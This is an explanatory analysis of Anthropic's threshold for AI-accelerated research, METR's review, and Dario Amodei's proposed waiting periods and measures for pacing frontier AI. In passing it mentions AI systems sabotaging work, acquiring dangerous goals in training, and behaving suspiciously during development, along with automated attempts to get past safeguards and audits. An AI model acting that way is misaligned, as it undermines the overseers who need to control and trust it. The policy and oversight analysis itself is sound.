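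The stated reason is that if AI research speeds up, every other danger in the policy could develop very quickly, including help with biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. When Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in 2024, it warned that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks. A model that is harmless in itself can therefore matter because of what it helps build a few months later.

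Earlier versions expressed the threshold in effective compute, the amount of training compute a model would have needed with older methods. If a company uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Two years of such growth in a single year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), the current policy's example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a higher baseline of about 35-fold a year, its estimate for early 2018 to early 2024, so its threshold was roughly a 1,000-fold increase in one year.

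At about 4.5 index points per doubling of effective compute, the current version's example of an 81-fold increase is 6.3 doublings, or 29 points, while the 2025 version's 1,000-fold increase is ten doublings, or 45 points. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which corresponds to about 29 points a year. That matches the current example but is well below the 2025 figure. The comparison is rough because the two versions may not count the same kinds of improvement.

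The July revision also narrowed the threshold. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI doubled the speed of research while other sources of progress declined enough to keep overall growth the same, because the two effects might continue to cancel out. That is reasonable for a rule about acceleration, but a developer in this position would still depend on AI for half of its progress, and its staff might understand less and less about how its models were developed. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to define.

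### Whether Anthropic has met the threshold

Anthropic's August risk report said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

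In November, after reading METR's broader assessment and Anthropic's policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed", as thezvi quotes her.

METR's central estimates alone would not quite meet the policy's threshold, which is capability growth at twice the earlier rate and twice what it would be without AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's growth is 1.9 times the first and about 1.6 times the second. The uncertainty is wide enough that both figures could exceed two, and the policy also lets Anthropic act on what it expects.

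Anthropic took that route. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it filed an amendment with the US securities regulator saying that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion was about a single released model, while the amendment was about where the company's research is heading.

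A threshold based on expectations is useful because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after that research has produced a model. According to the filings, Anthropic had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

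### What the policy requires next

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Under Anthropic's plan, the company will:

- record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the published principles for its models
- carry out ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
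- examine its models' behaviour systematically, including by looking at their internal workings and by trying to defeat its own audits
- become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes together
- publish its progress and findings, with review by at least one outside expert.

*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met a version of the fourth goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with outside participants' attempts to get past the company's safeguards against biological weapons. This work protects against people who misuse a model. The records of AI development matter more for controlling the models themselves, because a developer needs them to find out what its agents did while building a successor.

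The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers should be able to argue convincingly that no state could steal their models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe, and that training has not given them dangerous goals. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these standards alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

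Anthropic promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. That condition will rarely hold if the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says they usually are. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment" and that Anthropic can change the document at any time. The safeguards may still improve, but the policy gives little assurance that capability growth would stop if they did not.

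### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had raised the same problem in July in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. The letter, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, warns that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

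On 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democracies, and then coordination with other governments, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thought that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

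His second essay, published on 30 November, turned this into five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises them. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, submit to independent tests, and give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The government could block unsafe models. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

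The remaining principle is a waiting period. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities to improve the capabilities of later models, and that a government agency could extend the wait considerably. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from getting out of control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day waiting period to itself, with an exception for safety research.

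The wait applies to research inside the company, which rules on public releases would not cover. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes testing AI models before release, like new medicines, while development continues at full speed. That would protect customers, but an unreleased model, unlike a new drug, can help design its successor, and testing only before release would not affect that feedback.

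### What 60 to 90 days would change

At Anthropic's earlier growth rate of 15.5 index points a year, its models gained 2.5 points in 60 days and 3.8 in 90. At twice that rate, they gain 5.1 points in 60 days and 7.6 in 90, which is nearly the size of the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. By the time evaluators finished a 90-day study of one model, people and older models could have produced another that was about 7.6 points better, and the new model would then have to wait too.

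The wait would mainly affect how often one model can contribute to the next. If a developer needs a fixed time to build each model once its predecessor can help, then

rounds per year = 365 / (building time + waiting time)

with both times in days. Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview about two months later, as Todd notes. Anthropic finished the three internal models that METR studied between July and October, or roughly one every month and a half. The last row of the table imagines research so automated that building a model takes ten days.

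| Building time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 45 days | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait between rounds allows at most about four rounds a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however fast AI research becomes. Without a wait, the number of rounds has no such limit.

Today the effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because developers work on several models at once. With a 60-day wait, Anthropic's August or September model could have done little or no work on the model the company finished in September or October. But Anthropic could still have used older models to help train that later one.

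A rough calculation indicates how much using older models would slow AI research at present. Suppose the factor by which AI sped up Anthropic's research rose evenly from 1 (no speedup) in October 2025 to 1.6 a year later. If the company had always used models two or three months older, the factor in October 2026 would have been 1.5 or 1.45, and progress would have been 6% to 9% slower. A year at that reduced rate would set the company back three to five weeks.

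That is much less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Most of the year or two would have to come from his other proposals, especially the safety thresholds and the agency's power to extend a wait. The length of the wait also affects how much testing is possible. METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model, so 14 days is barely enough to run an existing test. Ninety days is enough for thorough testing and some repairs, but not always for building a new test, since the UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest cyber test.

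Limiting rounds does not limit growth either, because between rounds a developer could run more copies of an older model, and those copies could find a major improvement in training methods.

### What to measure

A waiting period needs a definition of a "significantly" stronger model. Training compute is the easiest quantity to write into law, and Anthropic used it in a June proposal for wider regulation. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wanted to eventually replace the compute figure with capability thresholds.

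Kaplan's article of 4 December explains why compute is a poor proxy for capability. In recent years, better algorithms have contributed more to capability growth than extra compute has. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a rule with a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Outsiders have also tended to overestimate how much compute the models used.

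A fixed compute limit also weakens over time. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. But Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total supply may indicate how fast it can progress, even though the compute used in one training run is a poor guide to what that model can do.

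Kaplan compares models by their capabilities instead, using the AECI. Scores on such an index depend on its benchmarks and scale, so a regulator that set a limit of five points would have to fix both in advance. Otherwise, a company could change its result by changing the index. If the regulator set a wait measured in days, it would need the index only to decide which models the wait applies to.

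In September, Anthropic suggested tracking the development process as well. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an index with six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. The share of Anthropic's research at that level rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A rise in this share could signal faster growth before new benchmark scores do, although companies have no standard way to measure it and may rely on AI to judge AI's work.

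Anthropic also reported that in one week of July, about 6% of its compute for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI agents carried out, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety research often needs less compute than training large models, so a low share does not prove neglect, but it would be more worrying if the share fell while capabilities accelerated.

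### Rivals that do not wait

According to The Indian Express, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it. The AI race has continued despite that support. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

Amodei answers that a law would bind all American developers equally. For China, he proposes tighter controls on advanced chips and better protection against the theft and copying of models. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but thinks that lead allows reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei estimates. China suspects that the calls for a slowdown are a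 coordinated attempt to hold it back, Observer reports, and chip controls will do little to reduce that suspicion.

At the present pace, a developer with a six-month lead could lose three to five weeks a year and still be ahead. But if AI could build a better model every ten days, a developer that obeyed a 90-day wait would build fewer than four a year, while one that ignored it could build 36. The wait would therefore slow developers most when it was most needed, which is also when companies and governments would be most tempted to cheat. To work in that situation, the proposal needs reliable ways to detect cheating, including abroad.

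### Hidden models and gamed measures

Violations of the waiting period are hard to detect because it applies to models that a company may never release. METR needed Anthropic to share scores for three unreleased models before it could establish that the company's growth had stayed fast. A developer could also keep a model officially "in training" while already using it to help with research.

The proposed solution is embedded evaluators, who could see when a model became usable and what the company did with it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them, but thezvi reports that the companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. To enforce a wait, an evaluator would need some of the most valuable of those secrets, such as which model improved which training method.

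Companies could also comply with the rules while defeating their purpose. thezvi doubts that a law could specify risk reports that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic already writes one framework for Californian law and another for its own use. A developer could similarly avoid a waiting period by making five improvements that are each too small to count as significant but add up to a significant one. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that completed a wait, but it would still need trustworthy tests.

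### Who would control the limits

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to suit its established companies. In Freedom Bunker's report, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, similarly argues that only large companies can afford the lawyers that such rules require, so they would write the rules and shut others out. He also asks who would supervise officials with the power to switch off AI.

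Anthropic's June proposal partly addresses the first complaint, because its revenue and spending conditions exempt small developers. Amodei also wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, so compliance would not protect an established company from lawsuits. But a start-up that grew large enough to challenge Anthropic would still face costs that Anthropic avoided during its own growth. Evaluators inside companies do nothing to reduce the separate danger that officials might abuse a power to block models.

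Other critics consider the plan too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes AI can be made safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi says Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to recognise in time that it should stop, and the company has admitted to investors that it noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened.
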